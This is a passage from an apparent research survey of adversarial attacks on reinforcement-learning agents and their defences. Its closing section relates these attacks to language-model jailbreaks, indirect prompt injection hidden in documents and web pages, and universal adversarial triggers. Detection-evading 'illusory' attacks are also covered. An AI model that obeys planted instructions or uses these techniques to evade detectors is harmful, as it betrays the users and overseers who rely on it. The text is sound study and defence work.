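Kos and Song studied timing independently in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017). They attacked an A3C agent that played Pong from 42 by 42 greyscale frames. They first compared gradient perturbations with random noise. Noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had little effect on the agent, while noise of up to 0.05 severely reduced its return. With the fast gradient sign method, a change of 0.001 was enough to do the same. The noise could only brighten pixels, while the gradient method also darkens some, but this is unlikely to explain a fiftyfold difference.

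They then kept the perturbation at 0.001 and varied the schedule:

| Schedule | Frames altered per episode | Effect on the return |
|---|---|---|
| New perturbation for every frame | All | Strong |
| New perturbation for every tenth frame, nothing in between | About 125 | Weak |
| New perturbation for every tenth frame, reused in between | All | As strong as the first |
| New perturbation when the value function is above 1.4 | About 120 | Strong |

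The third schedule shows that a perturbation computed for one frame still works on the next nine. Reusing it saves the attacker 90% of the gradient computations, which matters if the game runs faster than the attacker can compute. It does not make the attack harder to notice, because the attack still alters every frame.

The fourth schedule uses the value function, the agent's estimate of how much reward it will collect from the current frame onwards. In Pong, this estimate is high when the agent is close to winning a point. Kos and Song attacked only at those moments and did far more damage than they did with almost the same number of evenly spaced attacks. This is the clearest evidence from 2017 that timing matters, although it comes from one game and one training algorithm.

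A high value function means that the agent has a lot to lose, while a large preference gap suggests that its next action matters. For example, after the agent hits a ball that its opponent can no longer reach, the value is high, but no action can lose the point. A perfect rule would depend on how much the agent would lose from each possible mistake, which neither quantity gives on its own.

Kos and Song also retrained the agent while altering every frame with either noise or gradient perturbations. The retrained agent could withstand gradient perturbations, including ones larger or smaller than those it had trained on. Training on noise also helped, although Goodfellow and colleagues had found that it barely helped an image classifier. A likely reason is that Kos and Song's noise, up to 0.05 or 0.1 per pixel, was much larger than the test perturbations, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.01.

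They called these results preliminary and warned that slower, more thorough attacks might still succeed. One of their measurements supports the warning. They mapped the actions that the agent chose for slightly altered versions of a single frame. The map was fragmented, with small changes leading to different actions, and retraining seemed to fragment it further. The retrained agent had apparently learned to cope with one method of attack without becoming more consistent in general.

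### The worst action

Besides the timing, an attacker has to decide what the agent should do. Huang and colleagues only made the agent's preferred action less likely, and any other action would do. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, aimed for the worst action, which they defined as the one with the lowest Q-value in the agent's true situation. If a_w is that action, the attacker minimises

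−log π(a_w | s)

In the earlier example with Q-values of 2.0, 1.9 and −3.0, the gradient of this loss pushes the third Q-value up with a weight of 0.996. It pushes the other two down with weights equal to their softmax probabilities, 0.523 and 0.473. If the attack succeeds, the agent takes the third action, the most harmful one. Lin and colleagues had the same aim, since a DQN's least preferred action is also the one with the lowest Q-value.

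Following the gradient doesn't guarantee that the agent will take the worst action, so Pattanaik and colleagues tried many random step lengths along it and noted which action the agent would take after each. They then used the perturbation that led to the action with the lowest Q-value for the unaltered observation. A simpler version of the attack used random noise instead of the gradient.

They tested both versions on the classic control tasks cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and mountain car, where it has to get an underpowered car up a hill. The gradient version reduced the return most, followed by random search and then the method of Huang and colleagues. Since random search beat that method without using a gradient, much of the advantage probably came from checking the candidates before using one.

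The agents in these tasks receive only a few numbers, such as a position and a speed, so their weakness can't come from thousands of tiny changes adding up, which is how the linear account explains adversarial images. Agents that used smooth radial basis functions instead of a deep network were harder to attack. Pattanaik and colleagues suggest that deep networks are vulnerable because their output changes more abruptly from one input to the next.

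The accuracy of the Q-values limits how well the attack works. Pattanaik and colleagues assumed that a well-trained agent's Q-values are close to correct. But a Q-value estimates the return if the agent plays well afterwards, which an attacker who continues the attack will prevent. They also retrained agents under attack, mainly to prepare them for changes in the physics of the task. The retrained agents collected higher returns over a wide range of cart weights and pole lengths.

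### A chosen state

Other attackers want the agent to end up in a particular situation, such as a self-driving car hitting a chosen obstacle. Lin and colleagues called their method for this the enchanting attack. Before it starts, the attacker trains a video prediction model, which takes the current frame and a list of actions and predicts the frame that will follow them. To bring the agent to a target frame H steps later, the attacker repeats the following procedure at every step:

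1. Draw 2,000 random sequences of actions and predict the final frame for each.
2. Keep the 400 sequences whose final frames are closest to the target in L2 distance. Draw new sequences that resemble them, and repeat.
3. Take the first action of the best sequence and compute a perturbation that makes the agent choose it.
4. Observe the real next frame and plan again from there.

Replanning after each step keeps one failed perturbation from ruining the whole plan. The attacker needs no knowledge of the agent to build the prediction model, but does need it to compute the perturbations.

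For each test, Lin and colleagues created a target by taking random actions for H steps and saving the frame they reached. They then returned to the starting point and tried to lead the agent to that frame. In three of the five games, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time for targets less than 40 steps away. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the model predicted the future less accurately.

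These results show that an attacker can control an agent for dozens of steps, but they are weaker evidence that the attacker can cause a particular disaster. A target that random play can reach in 40 steps may not be far from where the agent would have gone anyway, and Lin and colleagues did not report how often the agent came that close without an attack. They also measured success by the similarity of two frames, so a small but decisive difference, such as the position of a ball, might barely affect the result.

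### A new long-term objective

The attacker must be able to specify a target state in advance as a frame. Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, replaced the target state with a reward the attacker chooses, which the agent collects for as long as the attack lasts. In their example, a delivery vehicle brings its goods to the attacker's property, which benefits a thief more than a crash would.

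They placed a second network, g, in front of the agent's network f. It receives the frames x and outputs a perturbation g(x), so the agent acts on

f(x + g(x))

Tretschk and colleagues treated this combination as a single agent and trained it by ordinary reinforcement learning on the attacker's reward. They kept the parameters of f fixed and updated only g. The final layer of g scaled down any perturbation whose L2 norm was over the limit. The attacker needs gradients from f during training, but afterwards g produces each perturbation in one pass without them.

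The victims were eight DQN agents that played Pong to win. The new reward gave one point whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's edge of the screen, whether or not the opponent was there. Without an attack, the agents accidentally scored about 100 of these points in 40,000 frames. Under attack, they scored about as many as agents that had trained for this goal from the beginning.

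The L2 limit was 2.8, about 17 times the L2 budget of Huang and colleagues at an ε of 0.001. Tretschk and colleagues acknowledged that the changes were visible but thought they would not disturb a human player. The new goal was also fairly close to the old one, since both required the agent to return the ball, so it is harder to tell from this experiment whether an attacker could impose a goal that needs skills the agent never learned.

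A simpler method sometimes worked about as well as g. It used an agent trained for the new goal to choose each action, then applied the fast gradient sign method to make the victim take it. Against the five agents that Tretschk and colleagues had trained themselves, this forced the intended action 86% to 95% of the time and earned about as many points. Against three agents that OpenAI had trained for longer, it succeeded only 49% to 61% of the time and earned far fewer points, while g still worked. The attack with g may be stronger because it learned from long-term results, including the effects of its own failures.

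### Attacks during training

The attacks so far leave the agent's parameters unchanged, so it should return to normal once the perturbations stop. Behzadan and Munir tried to corrupt the learning itself in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017). After each action, a DQN adjusts that action's Q-value towards

r + γ · max over a′ of Q̂(s′, a′)

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the next observation and γ is a discount on later rewards. Q̂ is a copy of the network that the training program updates at intervals. An attacker who alters s′ can change which action a′ has the highest Q-value, and therefore what the agent learns as well as what it does next.

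Behzadan and Munir assumed that the attacker can see and alter the frames but does not know the victim's parameters or design. The attacker trains a separate agent on the negated game score, so that it learns to lose, and trains a replica of the victim on the same observations as the victim. At every step, the losing agent selects an action, and the attacker computes a perturbation that makes the replica prefer that action. The attack relies on the perturbation transferring from the replica to the victim.

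In Pong, the attacked agent soon scored lower than an agent learning without interference, and it kept losing until the experiment ended. This shows that an attacker can stop an agent from learning to win. It is weaker evidence that the agent had learned the attacker's policy, because the perturbations continued throughout and the agent may have lost because each altered frame misled it at that moment. Removing the perturbations and checking whether the agent still played to lose would separate the two explanations, but Behzadan and Munir did not do this.

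As a defence, they suggested, but did not test, varying how often the agent acts randomly based on how well it is doing. The attack depends on the agent acting on what it sees, which it does more often as training reduces the share of random actions.

### Why lost return is a poor measure of harm

Most of these experiments measured an attack by how much return the agent lost. This is reasonable in a game, where only the score matters, but it can be badly misleading for a machine that moves among people. If an attack makes a robot stop, the robot collects no reward but may hurt nobody. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, criticise earlier work on robots for treating any failure of this kind as a safety problem. Under their own definition, based on an international standard for robots that work alongside people, a violation occurs when a dangerous tool comes too close to a person,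 the robot or an object moves too fast, or the robot touches something forbidden. By this measure, their attacks on two robot control models succeeded in 50% to 67% of cases, depending on the type of violation.

An attack can also cause harm with little effect on the return. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, from 2026, tested agents trained to collect reward while keeping a separate safety cost low, where the cost is the number of time steps at which the agent breaks a safety rule. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the attack raised the average cost per episode from 0.01 to 11.93, while the return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. Even with the smallest attack budget, the cost rose to 7.73 and the return was 254.7, so an owner who monitored only the return would have seen almost no change.

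The attacker had 20 recorded episodes of safe driving and a copy of the task to practise in, and used them to train two networks. One learned to tell safe drivers' observations from a learner's, and the other learned to predict the next observation. Using these networks and a substitute policy, the attacker chose the perturbation predicted to lead to the least safe-looking result.

An attack can even raise an agent's return, as *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) explains. A safe agent looks for the policy with the highest return among those that stay within the cost limit, so any policy with a higher return must exceed that limit. An attacker can therefore make a well-trained agent unsafe by altering its observations so that it collects more reward. The table shows the effect of this attack on two tasks. In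 Car-Run, a simulated car earns reward for speed but must obey a speed limit, and in Drone-Circle, a drone earns reward for flying in a circle that extends beyond its safe area.

| Task | Return without attack | Return under attack | Cost without attack | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 560.9 | 625.1 | 0.2 | 184.1 |
| Drone-Circle | 706.9 | 121.9 | 4.6 | 20.0 |

The attack on Drone-Circle reduced the return far more than the attack on Car-Run did, but the costs suggest that the Car-Run attack was more successful, though costs are not strictly comparable between tasks. Another attack on Drone-Circle took away only a tenth of the return but produced a higher average cost than the first, 29.0, although results varied widely between episodes. Liu and colleagues also found that an attack designed to reduce the return can keep an agent away from danger. On one task, it raised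 the cost less than random noise did.

In MetaDrive, the safety cost counted only the time steps when the car exceeded 10 km/h. Collisions and leaving the road ended the episode but added nothing to the cost. A cost of 11.93 means about 12 speeding steps in an episode of up to 1,001, which is a clear violation of the rule but not a series of crashes. The total cost can also understate harm when episodes end early. When the 2026 study used larger budgets on Drone-Circle, the drone broke the rule more often per step, but the total cost fell because up to 94% of the episodes ended early.

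A test on a small wheeled robot avoided this problem by counting every step the robot missed after leaving the track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 attacked runs, but in none of the 20 runs without an attack or the five with random noise. The attacker altered the numbers that the robot's software computed from the camera image and motion readings, so the test does not show that someone could do the same by changing what the camera sees.

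The choice of attack also affects which defence looks best. Liu and colleagues trained agents under their own attacks. On Car-Circle, a similar task with a car, this reduced the cost under the reward-raising attack from 89.2 to 1.7. A different defence, which penalises an agent for changing its output when its input changes slightly, left the cost at 84 or more. The 2026 study attacked agents that Liu and colleagues had released, using twice the nominal budget on that task, and found the reverse. The agents trained under attack had costs of 65 to 67, not far below the undefended agent's 96.8, while the best of the penalised agents had a cost of 0.8. The penalty can also reduce performance when there is no attack. On another task, it lowered the return from 1,137 to 553.

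## Why a per-frame limit does not bound an attack on an agent

An image classifier makes one prediction per image, so a limit on the perturbation limits the whole attack. An agent acts repeatedly, and each action affects what it faces next, so small errors can add up.

Suppose a warehouse robot drives down a 100-metre aisle at one metre per second. Every second it reads a compass, on which 0° means straight down the aisle, and a sensor that measures the distance to the far wall. An attacker may change each compass reading by at most 1° and each distance reading by at most one metre.

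In one attack, the attacker adds 1° to every compass reading. The robot turns until the compass shows 0°, so it drives 1° off course. It is 1.7 centimetres off after one second and 17 centimetres off after ten. It hits the shelves before the end of the aisle, where it would have been 1.7 metres off. In an aisle twice as long, the error at the end would be twice as large under the same limit.

In another attack, the attacker changes the distances:

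| Second | True distance | Distance shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 m | 51 m |
| 2 | 49 m | 48 m |
| 3 | 48 m | 49 m |
| 4 | 47 m | 46 m |

The robot could read each of these distances somewhere in the aisle, but it could not read them in this order, because it would have to cover three metres in one second and then roll back one metre. A program that compares consecutive readings would detect this attack immediately but find almost nothing wrong with the compass. The limit on single readings is therefore a poor guide to how much harm an attack can do and how easy it is to detect.

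### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formally defined attacks of this kind in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R, a discount γ on later rewards, and a probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The state-adversarial version adds a set B(s) of states that the attacker may show the agent in place of s. The agent acts on the state it is shown, but the environment continues from the true state. In the experiments, B(s) was an L-infinity norm ball.

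For an agent with a fixed policy π, the return under the worst possible attacker satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where the second sum runs over the next states s′. The set B(s) limits one step at a time, but the term γV(s′) covers everything that follows. The worst attacker may therefore cause a harmless error now to bring the agent somewhere more dangerous.

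Zhang and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a task that has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving leads from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1. The agent earns one point for moving out of state 1 and one point for staying in state 2 or 3. The attacker may show the agent any state at any time. The discount factor γ is 0.99, so a point at every step is worth 100 in total.

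| Policy | Return under attack from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The first policy is the best one without an attack, but it earns nothing under attack because the attacker can make it take the wrong action every time. Tossing a coin earns 50 from every state, since the attacker cannot influence an agent that ignores what it sees. In an ordinary decision process, there is always a deterministic policy that is at least as good as every other policy from every state. Here no such policy exists, deterministic or random, because only "always stay" earns 100 from states 2 and 3, and it earns nothing from state 1. The proof covers only policies that use just the current observation. It also assumes the attacker can show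 the agent anything, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises under a small budget.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. The return that an agent can lose is at most

2 · (1 + γ / (1 − γ)²) · (largest absolute reward) · D

where D is the largest change in the agent's action probabilities that any allowed perturbation can cause. With γ at 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the number in front of D is 19,802. The agent in the example has at most 100 to lose, so the bound is only informative if no perturbation shifts the probabilities by more than about half a percentage point. The factor grows roughly with the square of the number of steps that matter, which is the robot's compass problem in a more pessimistic form. And D measures a change in behaviour. A limit on the frames alone does not limit D.

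### Adversarial training without labels

The obvious defence was to copy adversarial training from image classification and attack the agent while it learns. Zhang and colleagues tested this on simulated walking robots trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the average return with no attack and under the strongest of five attacks.

| Training | Hopper, no attack | Hopper, attacked | Humanoid, no attack | Humanoid, attacked |
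|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,168 | 733 | 5,271 | 884 |
| Half of the steps attacked | 174 | 42 | 234 | 98 |
| All steps attacked | 6 | 4 | 141 | 113 |
| Penalty on changed actions | 3,523 | 1,403 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

The agents trained under attack barely learned to walk. On Pong, a DQN trained with half its frames attacked still lost every point under attack, and its score without an attack fell from 21 to 10.1.

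One likely reason is that an image classifier receives the correct label for every attacked picture, however badly it does, while an agent has to learn from the rewards it collects. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if the perturbations are too strong, the agent may never solve the task and so loses the feedback it needs to improve. The attack used in training was also poorly targeted, because it showed the PPO agents the nearby state with the lowest estimated value, which is not necessarily the state that makes an agent take the worst action. The table is therefore strong evidence against this training method but weaker evidence against adversarial training in general.

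The penalty in the last row, which also protected SA-DQN on Pong, comes from the bound. Zhang and colleagues proved that no perturbation of up to 1/255 would change any of SA-DQN's actions in their test games of Pong. A per-frame limit does bound the attack here, because the attacked game is identical to the normal one. On RoadRunner, another Atari game, the proof covered only 47.5% of the actions. Zhang and colleagues think guaranteeing a return is infeasible for most tasks, and a single changed action can lead to frames outside the proof.

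### An attacker that learns

Tretschk and colleagues had used the agent's gradients to train a network that steered the agent towards a new goal. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained an attacker without those gradients to minimise the agent's return. An agent with a fixed policy is part of the attacker's environment, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the attacker on the agent's reward with the sign reversed.

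All the attacks in the next table had the same L-infinity budget of 0.15. Ant is a simulated four-legged robot, and HalfCheetah is a two-legged one. Both earn reward for running forwards.

| Attack | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,687 | 7,117 |
| Random noise | 5,261 | 5,486 |
| Largest change in the current action | 1,759 | 1,836 |
| Action with the lowest estimated value | 268 | 489 |
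| Learned attacker | −872 | −660 |

Under the strongest earlier attack, the robots stopped moving but kept a small positive return, whereas the learned attacker made them run backwards. The per-frame limit was the same in every row, so it cannot explain why one attack reduced the Ant's return by 7% and another made it negative.

Even an agent that doesn't use a neural network can be vulnerable. In a small grid world, Zhang and colleagues computed the agent's best policy exactly and stored it in a table. The attacker could only make the agent observe a cell next to its real one, but still led it into a trap repeatedly. An agent with memory collected close to the full reward against the same attacker, because past observations help reveal where the agent really is.

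Memory alone did not protect the walking robots. An Ant agent with a recurrent network scored −513 under the strongest attack. Zhang and colleagues combined memory with two other changes: they trained the agent and a learned attacker in turns, and they penalized the agent when an attack changed its actions. This raised the score under attack to 3,765 for the Ant and 4,806 for the HalfCheetah, with only a moderate loss in score without an attack. Adversarial training can evidently work for agents if the training attacker is good enough.

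### Checking frames against each other

A defender can also use the sequence of frames. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a network to predict the next frame of an Atari game from the previous frames and the agent's actions. At every step, the defence does the following:

1. Predict the current frame.
2. Compute the agent's action probabilities for the predicted frame and for the frame it actually received.
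3. Add up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities.
4. If the sum exceeds a threshold, assume an attack and act on the predicted frame instead.

An agent might move up, stay or move down with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 given the predicted frame, and 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80 given the received one. The absolute differences sum to 0.80 + 0.02 + 0.78 = 1.60, out of a possible 2. This sum measures how much the perturbation changes the agent's choice of action, regardless of the perturbation's size.

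Lin and colleagues used three methods to attack about half of the time steps in five games, with a budget of 0.003. Their detector compared favourably with three designed for single images and could still identify the attack when 200 frames in a row were altered. However, they assumed that the attacker didn't know about the defence. The detector's predictor also reads altered frames, but it coped with them because the perturbations were designed to fool the policy. An attacker who knew about the predictor could try to fool both networks at once.

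The compass attack on the robot would also get past this check after the first second. When the robot estimates that it is driving straight, it predicts a reading of 0°, which is what the compass shows.

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, made this kind of consistency the attacker's budget. Let ρ be the probability distribution of everything the agent sees and does over an episode without an attack, and ρᵥ the same distribution under attack v. An ε-illusory attack solves

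minimise the agent's expected return subject to KL(ρ ‖ ρᵥ) ≤ ε

The KL divergence is the average of log(ρ/ρᵥ) over episodes without an attack. It measures how quickly an ideal observer gathers evidence that distinguishes episodes without an attack from episodes with one. If it is zero, no test on the agent's observations and actions can do better than guessing, and Franzmeyer and colleagues call the attack perfect, whatever the size of its perturbations.

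The example is a task with one decision. The environment starts in state A a third of the time and in state B two thirds of the time, and the agent must choose the action that suits the state.

| | Agent sees A | Agent sees B | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Attacker always swaps the states | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Perfect illusory attack | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The perfect attacker always shows B when the state is A, and shows A half the time when the state is B. The agent then sees each state exactly as often as usual. Always swapping the states does more damage, but what the agent sees then has a KL divergence of 0.23 per episode from what it usually sees. After 20 episodes, an observer who knew both distributions would typically have evidence of about 100 to 1 that something was wrong. Here, the attacker gives up only a sixth of the possible damage by staying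 hidden.

In larger control tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues found illusory attacks much harder to detect automatically than earlier ones, and a small study suggested that people also find them harder to detect. But their attacker has considerable advantages. It sees the true state and can practise against the agent's policy, and during the attack the agent receives no independent reward signal that could help it notice. The researchers conclude that better detectors may not be enough and that owners should also protect the sensors and the rest of the system.

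### Attacks without a perturbation

Some attacks change the true state rather than the agent's observations, so a limit on changes to the observations does not apply to them. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues trained an agent together with an adversary that applies forces to its body. The agent sees its situation correctly but still has to cope with those forces. The aim was to prepare agents for differences in mass or friction between training and use.

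The attackers in *Adversarial Policies* controlled an opponent in a simulated game, so the victim received only genuine observations. In one game, the victim was a humanoid runner that had to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker, although it never stood up and mostly lay contorted on the ground. Its training took less than 3% as many time steps as the victim's.

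To find out why the attack worked, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blind runner beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time, though it now lost 78% of its games against the normal blocker. This is convincing evidence that the attack worked through what the runner saw. Unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain its success, because blockers that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of the time.

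The attack was less reliable in sumo wrestling, where an opponent that falls over loses. An opponent that knelt in the middle of the ring made one victim fall in 88% of games, but two other victims lost only 62% and 45% of theirs, less often than they did against some normal opponents. The attack also worked poorly on four-legged wrestlers, perhaps because the opponent can control fewer of the numbers the victim receives as input.

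Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new blocker, trained against the retrained runner, then won at least as often as the first had. It physically tripped the runner instead of confusing it, so the retraining had removed only one of the runner's weaknesses.

The same approach worked on KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker plays Go badly by normal standards. Its best-known strategy is to let KataGo build a ring of connected stones, then surround and capture it before KataGo reacts. Human experts learned to do this without a computer's help. Every move is legal and every board position is real, so there is no perturbation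 to measure.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for KataGo: training on hand-made examples of the trick, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring. Go should be a favourable case for defenders, since the rules are fixed and the program is extremely strong.

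### Budgets in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have replaced the per-frame limit, adapted it to the situation, or kept it and added further limits.

Sun and colleagues, whose attack with realistic false frames defeated a noise-removing defence on Freeway in 2025, replaced it. Their attack uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. They ask whether a false frame is close to some frame that the game could really produce, even if it is far from the true one. They then define three further properties:

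- **Changed meaning:** the closest real frame shows a different situation from the true one.
- **Fit with history:** the frame could follow the last few frames that the agent saw.
- **Faithfulness:** the summed L2 distance between the shown and true frames over the last few steps stays below a limit.

These definitions still use norms, but the norms now measure the distance to any possible frame, or a total over several steps. Both are hard to compute, so the experiments used substitutes, such as how well a network trained on normal frames could reconstruct a false frame.

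The attack has two versions. In a driving simulator, one removed only a pedestrian from the image. The other showed the car a street it had supposedly already crossed, and continued this imaginary journey from frame to frame. The first version cut the defended agent's return to 18.8 and the second cut it to 4.8, compared with 40.3 for an ordinary agent that was not attacked. On Freeway, the second version changed 51.4% of the defended agent's actions, while a norm-limited attack with a budget of 15/255 changed 3.2%.

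Sun and colleagues found no attack that did best on all three properties. A vanishing pedestrian doesn't quite fit the earlier frames. An imaginary journey drifts away from what is really happening, so an agent that saw one true frame could detect the attack. At an attack rate of 25%, the imaginary journey also alters far more than a quarter of what the agent sees, because it generates false frames between attacks to keep the story consistent.

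Schott and colleagues adapt the budget to the situation. They require an attack to leave a share α of the return within reach. For each state and action, the best possible return under the attack must be at least

worst + α · (normal − worst)

where "normal" is the best return without an attack and "worst" the best return under the strongest allowed one. If these are 100 and 20 and α is 0.6, the agent must still be able to earn 68. On open ground this may allow a large perturbation. On a narrow bridge that the agent has to cross, it allows only a small one, because a larger one would make the task impossible.

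This budget is meant for training, so it doesn't describe what a real attacker would do. Schott and colleagues tested it on HalfCheetah and found that agents trained with a fixed perturbation size were robust mainly to that size. An agent trained with α set to 0.6 did better across a wide range of sizes and also without an attack. The method still needs a maximum L2 radius to define the worst case.

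Others keep the norm as a limit on each observation. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) attack teams of agents and argue that the limit stops the attacker from replacing observations altogether and keeps the changes similar to sensor errors. This is sensible, because if a position sensor is accurate to within two metres, a two-metre limit describes the equipment and does not depend on whether people would notice the change. But the compass attack shows that errors within a sensor's specification can still add up.

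Besides limiting the norm, Zhu and colleagues therefore cap the number of agents whose observations the attacker can alter, and require the team's return to stay close to normal to avoid detection. Within these limits, the attacker tries to cause as many safety violations as possible. They prove an upper limit on the added safety cost that is proportional to the size of the perturbation and to the square of the number of altered agents.

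## What carried over to language-model jailbreaks

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with such a request anyway. Some jailbreak methods come directly from the text attacks of 2017 and 2018, and some researchers call jailbreaks adversarial examples, but the definitions of the two terms differ in almost every part.

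### Two definitions side by side

As before, let f(x) be the model's output for an input x, and o(x) the answer a person would give. Let H be 1 if an output is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The attacker looks for an input x′ such that

adversarial example: f(x′) ≠ o(x′), where x′ is an altered version of x

jailbreak: H(f(x′)) = 1, where x′ can be anything

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used a condition of the second kind, with a list of toxic words in place of H.

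Checking the first condition requires knowing o(x′). Researchers avoided asking people for it by keeping x′ so close to x that the answer for x should still apply. The second condition contains neither x nor o, so there is no reason to keep the input close to an original. Rando and colleagues illustrate the difference by comparing an image classifier with a chatbot. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog, the classifier should change its answer, so the attack needs a limit on how much it can change the image. A chatbot should never produce certain outputs, whatever the input, so the attacker's goal doesn't require such a limit.

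The table also includes indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a language model will read while doing a task for someone else.

| | Adversarial example | Jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | A picture, text, recording or frame | None needed | A web page, e-mail or document |
| Required closeness | Usually a small norm, few edits or the same meaning | None | No standard limit |
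| Success | A wrong output, or one the attacker chose | Output the developer forbids | The model serves the attacker's purpose |
| Usual judge | A comparison with the known answer | A word list, another language model or a person | Often a check of the model's actions |
| Role of the user | Usually the victim, if there is one | The attacker | Often the victim |

Jailbreaks still require human judgment, but of the model's output rather than its input. In 2018, someone had to decide whether an altered film review was still negative, whereas now someone has to decide whether a reply is harmful. The word list that Carlini and colleagues used was usually right, but in a few cases it counted a reply as a success when the model swore and then said it was joking. Rando and colleagues report that most researchers now use a language model as the judge, and that many such judges count any reply other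 than a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. People without the right expertise can also find it hard to tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work.

It is also unclear which inputs should count. A chatbot that repeats harmful text supplied by the user produces harmful output, but this exposes no interesting weakness. Rando and colleagues know of no agreed rule for excluding such cases. Invalid examples in text attacks posed a similar problem, because an attack could be counted as a success when it had changed the correct answer.

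### Where hiding still matters

Adversarial changes had to be imperceptible because a third person might see or hear the altered input and object. A user who writes the whole prompt has no such person to hide from, and Carlini and colleagues accordingly say that a malicious user does not need stealth. They add that a malicious third party may face stricter limits.

Those limits are best known from indirect prompt injection. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), describes attackers who hide instructions in parts of a document that people don't see. The victim is the person who asks an assistant to summarise the document and gets a false summary or loses private data. Hidden voice commands involved the same three parties: an attacker, a device and an owner who was not supposed to notice. This resemblance doesn't show that one line of research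 led to the other.

Hidden text is invisible because of how software displays the document, so it can be long and need not be close to the original. Neither a norm nor an edit distance would measure how well it is hidden. If an agent reads web pages that nobody else looks at, the attacker may not need to hide anything from people, just as nobody was watching the frames that Atari agents received.

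The text of an attack may still have to get past software or the model itself. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentLAB*, a set of tests for language-model agents, that agents usually reject a planted order unrelated to the user's task. Their attacks therefore present each step as part of that task. Here, closeness means plausibility in context, which is more like the consistency sought in illusory attacks on game-playing agents than a small distance under a norm.

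### From HotFlip to universal triggers

The link between text classifiers and chatbots is easiest to trace through Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. HotFlip, which ranks edits by gradient, had looked for changes to one text at a time. Wallace and colleagues looked for a universal trigger, a short sequence of words that causes the same error when someone adds it to any text. With a for the trigger and t for the label the attacker wants, they solved

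minimise the average of L(f(a + x), t) over many texts x

where a + x is the trigger followed by the text. They ranked replacement words with HotFlip's estimate, averaged over a batch of texts. Finding the trigger takes access to a model's parameters, but using it takes none, so one person can find a trigger and anyone can use it.

They tested triggers on film reviews and on SNLI sentence pairs whose second sentence follows from the first. The table shows the accuracy of three models.

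| Texts | Trigger | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | "zoning tapping fiennes" | 86.2% | 29.1% |
| Negative reviews | "comedy comedy blutarsky" | 86.6% | 23.6% |
| Entailment pairs, model used in the search | "nobody" | 89.5% | 0.03% |
| Entailment pairs, model not used in the search | "nobody" | 90.9% | 0.5% |

The search excluded words that express sentiment, because adding "amazing" to a negative review might change the right answer. It is less clear that the trigger for sentence pairs leaves the right answer unchanged. "Nobody" in front of a sentence could be read as a clumsy denial, which would make "contradiction" a reasonable answer. But "championship", which is not a negation, also lowered accuracy on these pairs to below 1% in all three models tested.

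The sentence pairs also show why a single word can work on nearly every text. "Nobody" had the strongest statistical link with the label "contradiction" of any word in the SNLI hypotheses, and the models had learned to rely on such links. A trigger therefore reveals a general pattern in the model's predictions, not just a peculiarity of one input, which may be all an ordinary adversarial example reveals.

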